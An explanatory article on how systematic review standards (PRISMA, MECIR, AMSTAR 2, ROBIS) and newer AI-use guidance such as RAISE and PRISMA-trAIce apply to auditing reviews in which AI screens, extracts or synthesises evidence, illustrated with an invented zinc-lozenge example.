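# Auditing AI-automated evidence synthesis with systematic review standards

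## What is a systematic review, and which of its tasks do AI systems perform?

A systematic review answers a defined question by finding, selecting, appraising and combining all the relevant research under a method set in advance. It is the strictest common form of evidence synthesis, the wider family of methods for combining research findings. Clinical guidelines and decisions about drug licensing and insurance coverage draw on these reviews. Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, publishes some of the best known, along with a handbook on how to conduct them. The handbook's opening chapter, *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), says that method matters because decisions based on reviews affect people's lives and because a review used in a legal or regulatory process has to stand up to an audit.

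AI systems now sort search results, discard papers that look irrelevant and copy numbers from the rest. A few recent systems run the whole review process.

### One question, from protocol to report

Suppose a team wants to know whether zinc lozenges shorten the common cold in adults. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The team first writes a protocol, the plan for the review, and usually registers it publicly. The protocol splits the question into a population (adults with a new cold), an intervention (zinc lozenges), a comparison (dummy lozenges) and an outcome (days until the symptoms end), a scheme known as PICO. The team uses these parts to set its eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies to include. It might accept only randomised trials in which treatment started within two days of the first symptom.

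The protocol also sets out how the team will search, judge bias, combine results and rate its confidence in them. Lasserson and colleagues say the team should make these choices, as far as possible, without regard to what the studies found, because prior knowledge of the evidence can influence those choices. For example, a reviewer who remembers that the most impressive zinc trial started treatment on day three might easily find a reason to set the limit at three days.

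The team then turns its criteria into search queries, joining synonyms with OR and concepts with AND, and runs them in several bibliographic databases and trial registers. Cochrane expects searches to cover unpublished studies and all languages, since whether and where researchers publish can depend on their results. Some papers turn up in more than one database, so the team removes the duplicates. It also groups different reports of a single trial, such as a conference abstract and the later journal article, to avoid counting the same patients twice.

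Screening means deciding which retrieved records meet the eligibility criteria, first from the title and abstract and then, for the records that remain, from the full text. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* forbids reviewers to exclude a study merely because it reported the outcome in an unusable form, a rule that is easy to break by accident. For example, a zinc trial that reports only that there was no significant difference stays in the review, even though reviewers cannot use that result in a calculation.

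The team then copies each trial's characteristics and results into a structured form, a step called data extraction. It also judges each trial's risk of bias, which is how far the trial's design or conduct could have distorted its result. For example, participants who recognise zinc's strong taste may guess that they are getting the real treatment and report a shorter cold, so a careful reviewer would check how the dummy lozenges tasted.

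If the trials are similar enough, the team pools them. A common method weights each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise trials count for more. Say one trial finds that zinc shortens a cold by 2 days, with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds no effect, with a standard error of 1. Their weights are 4 and 1, and the pooled estimate is (4 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5, or 1.6 days. The team then rates the certainty of the evidence, usually with GRADE, a method that lowers the rating for problems such as biased trials, conflicting results or too few patients. Finally, it writes the report, which includes a flow diagram accounting for the records at each stage. Most teams follow PRISMA, a checklist of what the report should contain.

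### Why two people, and why a missed study is worse than a wasted hour

Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone. It requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study is eligible, and they must agree beforehand how to settle disputes. A second person is desirable but not mandatory for the first pass through titles and abstracts. Double extraction is mandatory for outcome data, which go directly into the pooled result, but only highly desirable for study characteristics. At each stage, the second person is there to catch mistakes and make it less likely that one person's preferences shape the selection.

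Errors are common enough to justify the effort. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items extracted in reviews contain errors, most of them minor. Teams largely follow the rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,271 reviews and related syntheses from Cochrane and two other publishers, covering 2017 to 2024. Among those that screened without machine learning, about 92% had two people screen at both stages.

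The two kinds of screening error have very different consequences. A wrongly included record wastes some reading time, and someone will probably exclude it at the full-text stage. A wrongly excluded study is normally lost for good, because nobody looks at it again. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) note that later stages also cannot recover a record that the search missed. In the zinc example, losing the trial that found no effect would raise the estimate from 1.6 days to 2, and a reader could not detect the error from the finished calculation.

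Cochrane therefore tells searchers to maximise sensitivity (recall) and accept reasonable precision. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest in the field, and they also expected higher recall than precision from a search, with or without AI.

These measures compare a tool's decisions with a reference standard, the set of decisions treated as correct, which usually comes from a completed human review. Suppose the zinc search returns 5,000 records, of which 20 are eligible, and a screener passes on 100 records, including 19 of the 20.

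- Recall is the share of truly eligible studies that the screener finds: 19 of 20, or 95%. Many authors call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of records marked for inclusion that are truly eligible: 19 of 100, or 19%.
- Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener correctly excludes: 4,899 of 4,980, or about 98%.

A reference standard made by people contains their mistakes. If a program finds an eligible trial that the human team overlooked, the find is scored as a false alarm.

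### How long it takes

This duplicated work is slow. Bugajska, Hild and colleagues (2025), in *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, followed registered reviews of animal studies and found a median of 11.5 months from start to journal submission and 16.2 months to publication. The teams had expected to finish in 6.8 months. For reviews of human clinical studies, they cite a median of 17 months. Borah and colleagues (2017) reported an often repeated mean of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication.

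The number of records to screen is also growing. Scotti and colleagues found that the average review in their sample screened 3,514 records in 2017 and 9,377 in 2024. At their assumed 30 seconds per title and abstract, the 2024 figure comes to about 78 hours for one person, or twice that in total if two people each screen every record. The number varies enormously between reviews, but it is easy to see why people who build AI tools started with screening.

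### The kinds of AI in use

The longest-established approach in everyday use is active learning. Reviewers label a few records as relevant or irrelevant, and the software fits a statistical model to the text and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. Each new human decision updates the model. If people screen the whole list, the ordering excludes nothing. The team saves a lot of work only by stopping early, which requires a stopping rule, such as quitting after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. If the first batch is unrepresentative, the model may rank an eligible trial with unusual vocabulary so low that the team stops before reaching it. ASReview and Rayyan use active learning, and Covidence, a popular platform for managing reviews, has ranked records by default since 2022.

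With trained classifiers, by contrast, developers train the model once on a large set of labelled records, and reviewers use it without further training. Cochrane's RCT Classifier scores each record for how likely it is to describe a randomised controlled trial. Records above a threshold go on to further screening, and the software discards the rest. The classifier could remove an observational study of zinc, but it cannot distinguish a zinc trial from a trial of cough syrup. Another such system, RobotReviewer, extracts trial characteristics and drafts risk-of-bias judgements.

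Most review teams that report using machine learning for screening already let the software exclude some records that no person has seen. Scotti and colleagues found 115 syntheses that used machine-assisted screening, of which 96 let the software exclude some records automatically and 19 used it only to set the order in which records were screened.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces and classifies text in response to written instructions. The reviewer gives it the eligibility criteria and an abstract, and asks for a decision with a reason. Given the full paper, the same model can fill in an extraction form or draft answers to the questions of a risk-of-bias tool. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026) explain that LLMs are appealing because they need no large training set for the task and reviewers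 don't need to know how to program. However, Delgado-Chaves and colleagues (2025, summarised by Cruz and colleagues) tested 18 LLMs on three reviews and found that the results depended strongly on how the team had worded its eligibility criteria.

AI search assistants such as Elicit, Consensus and Perplexity take a question in ordinary language and return papers, often with a summary. JBI, an evidence-synthesis organisation at Adelaide University, recommends them for two modest tasks, suggesting synonyms and finding a few relevant papers from which to harvest search terms. One reason for caution was that database queries written by ChatGPT had higher precision but lower recall, when systematic reviews prioritise recall. Wang and colleagues reported this in 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then.

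Agents are LLMs that carry out a sequence of actions, such as running code or saving files, with limited human direction. In PARIS, built by Cruz and colleagues, a conductor agent passes each step to one of 15 specialised agents and checks that a well-formed output file exists before it starts the next. Ordinary code handles retrieval and arithmetic. The run stops three times for a person to decide on borderline papers, the adequacy of the collected studies, and the outline of the write-up. PARIS produces reviews that map a field and does not pool trial results. LUMEN, another 2026 system, uses 11 agents for reviews with meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of results). Meta-pipe continues through the GRADE rating to a draft manuscript. The otto-SR workflow covers screening, extraction and risk of bias.

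Most actual use is much narrower than that. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026) counted 134 uses of AI in 111 reviews. The right-hand column below gives the counts. The middle column omits agents because, depending on the system, they can perform any of these tasks.

| Task | Kinds of AI that perform it | Uses counted |
|---|---|---|
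| Writing the search strategy | LLMs, search assistants | 10 |
| Supplementary searching | Search assistants, tools that follow citations | 3 |
| Title and abstract screening | Active learning, trained classifiers, LLMs | 88 |
| Full-text screening | LLMs | 4 |
| Data extraction | LLMs, trained classifiers | 21 |
| Risk of bias | LLMs, trained classifiers | 5 |
| Synthesis | LLMs | 3 |

### How widely reviewers use them

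Estimates of how widely automation is used in evidence synthesis range from about 5% to 89%, mostly because they measure different things. The low figure comes from Scotti and colleagues, who counted only published syntheses whose authors stated that they had used machine learning. That share rose from none in 2017 to 12.1% in 2024, when a further 36.9% named a tool with optional machine learning but did not say whether it was switched on. The high figure comes from a 2022 survey, cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, in which 89% of 253 respondents had ever used any kind of automation tool. The survey applied a much looser test and predates the spread of LLMs.

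Fotovvat, Koutentaki and colleagues examined Cochrane cancer protocols in *Niche or Common Practice?*, a conference abstract from November 2026. Of the 24 protocols published in 2025, 19 mentioned a platform that its maker markets as having AI features, compared with one in five in 2014. These figures are weak evidence about AI use, because nearly every protocol that mentioned a platform mentioned Covidence. Covidence had no machine learning before 2022, and a team can use it simply to keep records in order.

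A review team that discloses AI use may not have used it to handle the evidence. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* reports that, in a 2026 sample of 188 reviews with an AI statement, 92% of the teams had used the tools in writing the manuscript.

By mid-2025, most new research on review automation used LLMs. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on the subject. Of those from the three months to June 2025, 34.0% used an LLM with only a prompt, 14.2% built a more structured LLM workflow, and 8.5% added document retrieval, further training or agents. Another 29.2% relied on off-the-shelf software. Because these shares describe methods research up to mid-2025, ordinary review teams were probably using less advanced methods at the time, and developers are probably building more advanced ones now.

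An editor or guideline panel that receives an AI-assisted review will apply the standards it already has. Methodologists wrote those standards for human reviewers, who tire, skip lines, and lean towards the result they expect. Two people working independently seldom make the same mistake on the same record, so comparing their decisions reveals most mistakes. Two runs of one model may well make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. An LLM can copy a number from the wrong row of a table, as a tired person might, but it can also produce a plausible number that appears nowhere in the paper. It is therefore an open question whether an auditor using these standards can detect the errors an AI system makes.

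## What do systematic review standards require, and can each requirement be tested on an AI system?

An editor checking an AI-assisted review can use reporting guidelines, which list what authors should report; conduct standards, which specify how reviewers should work; and appraisal tools, which help outsiders rate the finished review. The distinction matters because an AI system can help a team write an exemplary report of a badly conducted review.

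### What authors have to report

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a report should contain, from the title to the availability of the data. Authors can satisfy several of them by reporting that they did not do something. Under item 24, they give the review's registration number or state that they did not register it. Under item 8, they state how many people screened each record, and they satisfy the item even if only one person did. Page and colleagues therefore warn against using the checklist to judge how well a team conducted its review.

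The PRISMA 2020 items on selection, data collection and risk of bias all cover automation tools. The companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, lists the details review authors should report about selection. These include whether software excluded records by itself or only double-checked human decisions, which version of a classifier the team used, how they trained and validated it, and any threshold or stopping rule.

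Authors also have to report automated exclusions in the flow diagram. PRISMA's template has a box for records that automation tools marked as ineligible before screening, and its footnote requires authors to count the records that people excluded separately from those that software excluded. If software discards 3,000 of the 5,000 records in the zinc search and people reject another 1,900, the diagram should show both figures. A reader would then know that no person had looked at 3,000 of the records, but not whether an eligible trial was among them.

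These instructions suit trained classifiers and active learning better than LLMs. The list for selection does not mention the prompt, although a prompt's wording can change an LLM's decisions much as training data can change a classifier's. Authors could publish their prompts under item 27, which covers data, code and other materials, but the item only requires them to say which materials are public.

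*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) added a 16-item checklist that covers only the search. Authors should include each search strategy exactly as they ran it, date each search, report the number of records from each source and explain how they removed duplicates. Even a search that looks fully reported can be hard to repeat. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian as co-author had reproducible searches, and they note that specialists still disagree about what "reproducible" means.

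An auditor can rerun a database query written by an LLM as easily as one written by a librarian, because the database retrieves the records in both cases. If the team instead asked an AI search assistant, the exact wording of its question is much less useful, because the assistant's provider may have changed the model or the index since then.

### What reviewers have to do

*Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews* (MECIR; Higgins, Lasserson and colleagues, 2023) condenses the methods advice in Cochrane's handbook into rules, which are numbered C1 to C75 for a new review. Cochrane groups them by stage. The first 23 cover the protocol, and the rest cover the work from searching to rating the evidence. Each standard is either mandatory or highly desirable. A team must justify breaking a mandatory standard but can skip a highly desirable one without giving a reason.

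Cochrane replaced MECIR's reporting standards with PRISMA in August 2023 and had issued no newer version of MECIR by July 2026. MECIR acknowledges in its introduction that semi-automated tools have changed how teams produce reviews, but its standards for selecting studies and extracting data still call for "two people".

Most of the standards come with a rationale, which helps when applying them to an AI system. The rule in C39 that two people work independently, for example, is meant to reduce mistakes and limit the influence of one person's biases. An auditor can ask whether a given arrangement of people and models achieves those aims, even if it does not fit the rule's wording.

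Outsiders cannot watch a team at work, so they have to check its conduct through the records it keeps. MECIR makes some of these records compulsory. Teams must document their searches in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, and should be able to provide their completed data collection forms if the Cochrane group responsible for the review asks for them.

### How appraisers rate a finished review

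AMSTAR 2 is a questionnaire for rating reviews of healthcare interventions. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, wrote its 16 items so that "yes" is always the good answer, and some items also allow "partial yes". If the review gives no information on an item, the answer is "no". Seven items are critical because a failure on any of them could undermine the whole review:

- a protocol registered before the work began
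- an adequate literature search
- reasons for excluding individual studies
- a satisfactory assessment of risk of bias in the included studies
- appropriate statistical methods for combining results
- attention to risk of bias when interpreting the results
- an investigation of publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished.

The appraiser rates confidence in the review by the number and severity of its weaknesses, not by adding up points. Confidence is high if the review has at most one non-critical weakness, and moderate if it has more than one. One critical flaw makes confidence low, and two or more make it critically low.

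Duplicate study selection and duplicate data extraction are both non-critical items. Suppose one LLM screens all the zinc records and extracts all the data, nobody checks its work, and the review satisfies every other item. The review has two non-critical weaknesses, so its default rating is moderate. If two people had extracted the data, the rating would be high, even though a single unchecked model had decided which trials to include. Shea and colleagues allow appraisers to lower the rating for multiple non-critical weaknesses and encourage them to choose their own critical items in advance. Auditors of AI-assisted reviews would have good reason to make duplicate selection critical.

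ROBIS has a narrower purpose than that: to judge whether flaws in a review could have biased its results or conclusions (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016, *ROBIS*). The assessor may first check that the review's question matches the one at hand, and then examines four domains: the eligibility criteria, the identification and selection of studies, data collection and appraisal, and the synthesis. In each domain, the assessor answers a set of signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and rates concern as low, high or unclear. If every answer is "yes" or "probably yes", concern is low.

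The final phase rates the overall risk of bias. A review with a known weakness can still be rated low risk if its conclusions account for the weakness. A team that openly used an unreliable screener might therefore avoid a poor rating by drawing suitably cautious conclusions.

ROBIS and Cochrane's MECIR standards differ on which screening stage needs two independent reviewers. ROBIS calls for at least two reviewers to screen titles and abstracts independently, but allows one to check the other's decisions at the full-text stage. MECIR requires independence only for the final decision. A team that paired one person with an LLM to screen titles and abstracts would therefore break no mandatory Cochrane rule, but a ROBIS assessor would have to decide whether the LLM counts as a reviewer.

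### Eight requirements applied to AI

The table lists eight common requirements from these documents. The third column is an interpretation based on each rule's purpose, because the standards include little about what an AI system would have to do.

| Requirement | What it assumes about a human reviewer | What would count as meeting it with AI | Can an outsider observe compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
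| Protocol registered in advance | Someone who knows the results may bend the rules to suit them | A dated protocol that names the model, version, prompt and any stopping rule | Partly: the date is public, but earlier trial runs may not be |
| Reproducible search | The searcher writes queries that a database follows literally | Exact queries, dates and record counts | Yes for databases, by rerunning the queries; much less for AI search assistants |
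| Independent selection by two people | Their mistakes and biases differ | A second screener that cannot see the first one's decisions and tends to miss different studies | Not from the report alone: an auditor needs both sets of decisions and some studies known to be eligible |
| List of exclusions with reasons | The reviewer read the paper and acted on the stated reason | A reason for each exclusion, with the passage that supports it | Mostly: anyone with the paper can check the reason |
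| Duplicate extraction of outcome data | Two people seldom make the same copying error | Separate extractions, with each number linked to its place in the paper | Yes for accuracy, if the team shares its data |
| Risk of bias judged for each study | The reviewer understands how a study can go wrong | A judgement with supporting quotations, checked by a competent person | Partly: quotations are easy to verify, judgements are not |
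| Conflicts of interest declared | Reviewers know their own interests and will disclose them | Disclosure of ties to the tool's maker, and tests of whether the model favours certain results | Partly: declarations are public, but a model's leanings show up only in tests |
| Data, code and materials available | Forms and code capture most of what the reviewer did | The same, plus prompts, settings and raw outputs | Yes |

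Registration is a weaker safeguard when a model does the screening. A team that screened by hand and disliked its first selection of trials would need weeks to screen everything again under different criteria. With an LLM, a team can run a prompt, see which trials it selects, reword it and run it again the same afternoon, then register only the version it prefers. To rule this out, an auditor would need the provider's usage logs or some other record that the team could not edit.

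Conflict-of-interest requirements are hard to apply to an AI system. A declaration on behalf of an LLM would be pointless because it has no financial or career interests, but its output may still be biased towards conclusions that were common in its training text. The people on the team may have ties to the company that sells the tool, and PRISMA's item on competing interests is broad enough to cover those ties.

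The reason an LLM generates for excluding a study may not reflect what produced the decision. That hardly matters for this audit, because the auditor can check the reason against the paper, for example to see whether a trial enrolled only children.

### Are two AI screeners independent?

*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* defines reviewers as working independently if they are "unaware of each other's decisions". Two runs of the same LLM in separate sessions meet that definition. Whether they achieve the two aims of MECIR's rule depends on how often both runs are wrong about the same record.

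A second screener protects a review less when both screeners miss the same studies. Suppose a review has 400 eligible studies and each screener misses 20 of them, or 5%. A third person settles every disagreement correctly, so the review loses a study only if both screeners reject it. If their errors are unrelated, the second screener will miss about 5% of the 20 studies that the first one missed, so the review loses one study. The other 38 misses, 19 by each screener, cause disagreements, which the third person corrects. If the screeners share half of their misses, the review loses 10 studies and they disagree about 20. If they miss exactly the same studies, the review loses all 20 and the screeners never disagree about an eligible study.

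An auditor who looked only at agreement would therefore rate the worst pair highest. Many review teams report how well their screeners agreed. High agreement between two people is reasonable evidence that both understood the criteria, but between two runs of one model it may show only that the model is consistent.

Two runs of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt. They differ mainly because LLMs normally choose words with some randomness. Repetition can therefore catch an occasional slip on a borderline record, but it is unlikely to correct a misreading. If the zinc protocol requires treatment within two days of the first symptom, and the model takes this to exclude any abstract that says only "early treatment", it will probably make the same mistake on every run.

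Two models from different companies should do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Their developers may have trained them on much of the same text, and the review team will probably give them identically worded criteria. If a criterion is ambiguous, both models may misread it in the same way. The PRISMA definition doesn't address such shared errors, because it concerns only whether the screeners saw each other's decisions.

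A person and a model are probably the pair least likely to make the same mistakes. The person gets tired and skips lines, while the model may misread a criterion that any clinician would understand. But to select studies independently, the person has to decide before seeing the model's answer. Someone who sees the answer first is checking it, and may be inclined to go along with it. Someone who reads only the records that the model kept cannot recover any that it wrongly discarded. In a joint position statement (Flemyng, 2025), Cochrane and three other review organisations call for human oversight of any AI use and back RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible use. Oversight limited to checking the model's answers or reading the records it kept would not amount to independent selection.

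Two human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they work from one protocol and often train together. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* gives as an example of good reporting a review in which three researchers screened the first 100 records and discussed inconsistencies until they agreed, before screening the rest in pairs. This practice is sensible, but any misunderstanding that remained after the discussion would have affected all three. The standards have never required teams to measure how often human reviewers make the same errors.

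An auditor can measure how much any two screeners' errors overlap by testing both on a set of studies known to be eligible. If their errors were independent, the share of studies that both miss would be about the product of their miss rates. For miss rates of 5% and 8%, that is 0.4%, or about two studies in 500. If both screeners miss the same 15 of the 500, their errors clearly overlap. Few reviews contain close to 500 eligible studies, so the auditor would have to pool results from many reviews, and the answer might not hold for a new topic.

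### What happened when raters used both tools on 200 reviews

If appraisal tools are to be used for audits, different auditors should reach similar verdicts with them. Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS to the same 200 reviews in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*. They recruited 27 volunteers with experience of review methods, trained them and wrote extra rules for interpreting vague items. The volunteers had to support their answers with quotations from the review. About 85% of the reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, so the results describe human work from before LLMs.

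On AMSTAR 2, 73% of the reviews were of low or critically low quality, and on ROBIS, 81% were at high risk of bias. Nearly all the best ratings went to Cochrane reviews. Of the 68 Cochrane reviews, 38 were high quality on AMSTAR 2 and 37 were at low risk of bias on ROBIS, compared with only one of the other 132 reviews on each tool. Cochrane reviews were overrepresented, so a random sample would probably have done worse.

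AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS gave opposing verdicts on 18 reviews (9%). Lunny and colleagues traced these conflicts to items that appear in only one tool. AMSTAR 2 covers the list of excluded studies and the funding of the included ones. ROBIS covers the appropriateness of the eligibility criteria and whether the authors exaggerated their findings.

Agreement between raters was fair to good. Junior and senior assessors gave the same answer more than 70% of the time on three-quarters of the items. Agreement was lowest, at just under 60%, on whether the search was comprehensive and whether the team had searched appropriate sources. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Two raters who each answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of their answers. Lunny and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Pieper and colleagues that corrected for chance, using a scale on which 0 is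 chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among its four raters was only 0.30 with AMSTAR 2 and 0.28 with ROBIS.

The median assessment took 51 minutes with AMSTAR 2 and 64 minutes with ROBIS, not counting the time needed to read the review. Good practice calls for two assessors, so one appraisal takes roughly two hours of work, plus reading and discussion. That is a tiny share of the total effort for a review that took a year, but a large share if an AI system can draft the review in a day. The team collected its ratings partly to train an AI tool to do the appraisals.

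A poor overall rating is hard to interpret in an audit of AI, since nearly three-quarters of the human reviews in the sample would have failed too, often for lacking a protocol or omitting details of their methods. An auditor would learn more by having raters assess human and AI-assisted reviews of similar questions, without knowing which was which, and comparing the answers item by item. The auditor should also choose the tool beforehand, because about one review in eleven could pass or fail depending on the choice. For automated screening, AMSTAR 2 has the advantage of requiring a list of excluded studies. ROBIS is better suited to detecting a summary that overstates its evidence.

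Appraisers using AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS judge the methods that a review team describes. They can check a search strategy for missing terms, but neither tool requires them to rescreen a sample of rejected records or extract the trial data again. A model could therefore drop 5% of the eligible studies without the appraisers noticing.

### Does complete reporting show that a review is right?

A review can satisfy all 27 PRISMA items and still report the wrong number. The zinc team, for example, could lose the trial that found no effect and still describe its search, screening and calculation truthfully and in full. Years before LLMs were in common use, Shea and colleagues pointed out that good reporting may reflect how well the authors write more than how they conducted the review. LLMs write fluent methods sections, and most teams in the 2026 sample that disclosed AI use had used it for the manuscript,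 so a polished report is now weaker evidence of careful work than it was in 2017.

The usual argument for reporting standards is that readers can't check methods a review doesn't describe. Page and colleagues argue that complete reporting lets readers judge whether the methods were appropriate and how far to trust the findings, and helps others repeat or update the review. The ROBIS pilot offers some support for this. Two assessors rated five domains (the four main ones and the overall judgement) in each of eight reviews, and agreed on 26 of the 40 ratings (65%). On the four Cochrane reviews, which usually describe their methods in more detail, they agreed on 18 of 20. Whiting and colleagues found that some of the disagreements arose because the assessors handled missing information differently. They also point out that the Cochrane reviews may have been better, and therefore easier to rate.

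Both sides are right, but the defence works much better for some items than for others. An auditor can rerun a search strategy, compare a table of extracted data with the original papers, and look up a sample of excluded studies, but has nothing to test in a statement that two reviewers worked independently. For AI-assisted reviews, the most useful items are those that produce something an outsider can check, and they deserve more weight in an audit than statements about procedure.

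AI systems have an advantage over people in recording why they rejected each record. MECIR's C41 requires a team only to count the records it rejects on title and abstract, and to give individual reasons for studies that a reader might have expected to find in the review. Asking people to write a reason for each of several thousand obvious rejections would be unreasonable, but an LLM can do so with little extra computation. An auditor could then draw a random sample of the rejected zinc records and compare each abstract with the stated reason.

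## What rules have review organisations written for AI, and are they followed?

The standards for human reviewers contain little about AI beyond PRISMA's instructions on automation tools. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups wrote additional rules, among them the main review organisations, a team of engineers in Hamburg, and bodies concerned with the value of new treatments. The groups largely agree that people remain responsible for the review and that authors must disclose how they used AI. But nobody seems to have set a limit on how many eligible studies an AI screener may miss.

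### The joint position statement

In November 2025, Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a shared set of rules for their authors. The rules, set out in Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues' *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (2025), cover everything from rule-based software to LLMs, so a team using a ten-year-old classifier has the same duties as one using a chatbot.

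Flemyng and colleagues say that authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They also hold authors accountable for the decision to use AI and for its effects, so a team whose AI screener wrongly excludes a trial cannot blame the vendor.

To justify using a tool, a team has to show that the tool is methodologically sound, will not make the conclusions less trustworthy, and suits the particular review. Published evaluations can provide much of the evidence, especially if the evaluators had no stake in the result and worked on a similar topic. A team that is still unsure may need to pilot the tool on its own records, which takes time and skill.

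Flemyng and colleagues also let a team justify using a tool by citing an earlier review of similar scope whose authors properly justified using the same tool. This will save many teams some work, but a third review could then cite the second, which cited the first, and all three would depend on one test, possibly of a model that the vendor has since replaced. An auditor should trace such a justification back to the original test.

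Authors have to disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as decisions on eligibility, data extraction, risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings, and the text of a plain-language summary. They generally don't have to mention software that only corrected spelling or grammar. For each tool, they should report its name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations, their justification for using it, and any interests they have in it. They should publish prompts, outputs and code only where this is "possible and practical", although an auditor would need those files to repeat the work.

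The plan belongs in the protocol, and the statement includes a fill-in-the-blank template for it. For the zinc review, an entry might name an LLM and its version, state that it will screen titles and abstracts with a given prompt, and cite a test on earlier trials of cold remedies.

The four organisations also require human oversight, but they do not specify how much. Flemyng and colleagues say the foundation of that oversight is weighing up whether to use AI. A team could therefore argue that it met the requirement by choosing and piloting an AI screener carefully, even if nobody looked at the records the screener rejected.

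### What RAISE adds

The statement applies RAISE, the recommendations on responsible AI use, to the four organisations' authors. Nine of its 13 authors also helped write RAISE, so their support for it is hardly independent. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the project began with a survey that drew 164 responses, and a single paper followed in September 2024. By summer 2025, a group of more than 30 authors had expanded it to three papers: one on each role's duties, one on building and evaluating tools, and one on choosing and using them. The current version dates from April 2026.

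Thomas and Hair gave their talk that month to a committee of the US National Academies. The agenda, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), shows that the committee is updating the Academies' standards for systematic reviews, so RAISE may influence those too.

Reviewers have much the same duties under RAISE as under the joint statement. Organisations that produce reviews, many of which also publish them, should write AI standards into their policies, support authors in following them, and monitor how their own people use AI. Methodologists should evaluate tools impartially and share their data. Developers should explain how a tool works, publish their tests of it, disclose its limitations and their own interests, and keep monitoring it after release.

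The duties of developers are the hardest to enforce because developers do not answer to review organisations, whose only recourse is to refuse reviews that rely on poorly documented tools. A vendor can also judge its own compliance. Nested Knowledge, a software company, explains in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* how its design aligns with RAISE, while stating that it has no endorsement from the RAISE authors.

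The paper on evaluation includes a rule that developers should write their prompts on one set of records and test them on another. If they keep rewording a prompt until it gets every record in a sample right, its score on that sample is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones. Evaluators should also test each tool in a multi-stage workflow separately, since a good final result could hide a weak step.

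For choosing a tool, RAISE offers a "responsible handover framework". Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, demonstrate it on a review of public health measures against the effects of climate change. A national government needs the review quickly, and the team would like an AI tool to screen titles and abstracts. The team works through five sets of questions:

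- What is the tool for, and does that match the task and the planned level of human oversight?
- Where did the training and test data come from, and do they resemble this review?
- Has anyone validated the tool, and does it perform well enough?
- Can the team use it competently, and what will it cost?
- Are the licence, documentation and data protection acceptable?

The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, or stop. Flemyng and Lenkewitz suggest reconsidering if, for example, nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, only the developer has tested the tool, or the team cannot audit its output. To explain why test data must be separate from training data, they compare a medical student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper with one who scored 68% honestly. An LLM may have the first student's kind of advantage if its training text included the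 published reviews later used to test it.

RAISE also distinguishes validation from verification. Validation means showing that a tool performs well enough for a particular review, perhaps through a study within a review (SWAR), an experiment on methods run inside an ongoing review. Verification means checking the tool's output. Thomas and Hair call for validation when AI screens, extracts data or assesses quality, and for verification when it drafts text or translates a search query for another database. This division makes sense because a librarian can read a translated query in a few minutes, whereas checking all 4,900 rejected zinc records would mean repeating the screening.

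The April 2026 talk included an expanded version of the joint statement's protocol template. Authors must now also state the degree of human oversight, including any steps to review or override the tool's output. This partly closes the gap in the 2025 version, since an editor can see how many exclusions a person will check.

### The dispute over PRISMA-trAIce

In December 2025, engineers at an aircraft production institute in Hamburg proposed PRISMA-trAIce, an extension of PRISMA 2020 for reviews that use AI as a tool. Their paper, *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst et al., 2025), describes a checklist of 14 items, but its table lists 17.

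The checklist is much more specific than the joint statement. Authors should report the full prompt and settings such as temperature (which controls how random an LLM's word choices are), and explain how they revised the prompt after early results. They should also report how many people checked the AI's output, whether those people worked independently, how the output was presented to them, and what proportion they checked. An auditor could use this to tell whether a second screener decided before seeing the model's decision or merely approved it. An adapted version of PRISMA's flow diagram also distinguishes AI systems that judge records from simple tools, such as those that remove duplicates.

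Holst and colleagues built the checklist by adapting items from existing guidelines for medical AI research. They did not run a Delphi study, in which experts vote on items over several rounds, or hold a consensus meeting. They argue that a guideline that takes several years to develop could be out of date by the time it is published, and that undisclosed AI use is a greater risk than an imperfect checklist. They propose revising the checklist every year with suggestions from the research community.

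The PRISMA Executive, which oversees the official guidelines, refused to endorse the PRISMA-trAIce checklist. In *PRISMA-trAIce*, a letter published on 18 August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) object that the developers did not follow the procedure for PRISMA extensions and gave very little information on how they selected the items. They argue that users take the PRISMA name to mean that experts developed a guideline by rigorous consensus. Authors might also be unsure how to combine the new checklist with PRISMA 2020 and its official extensions.

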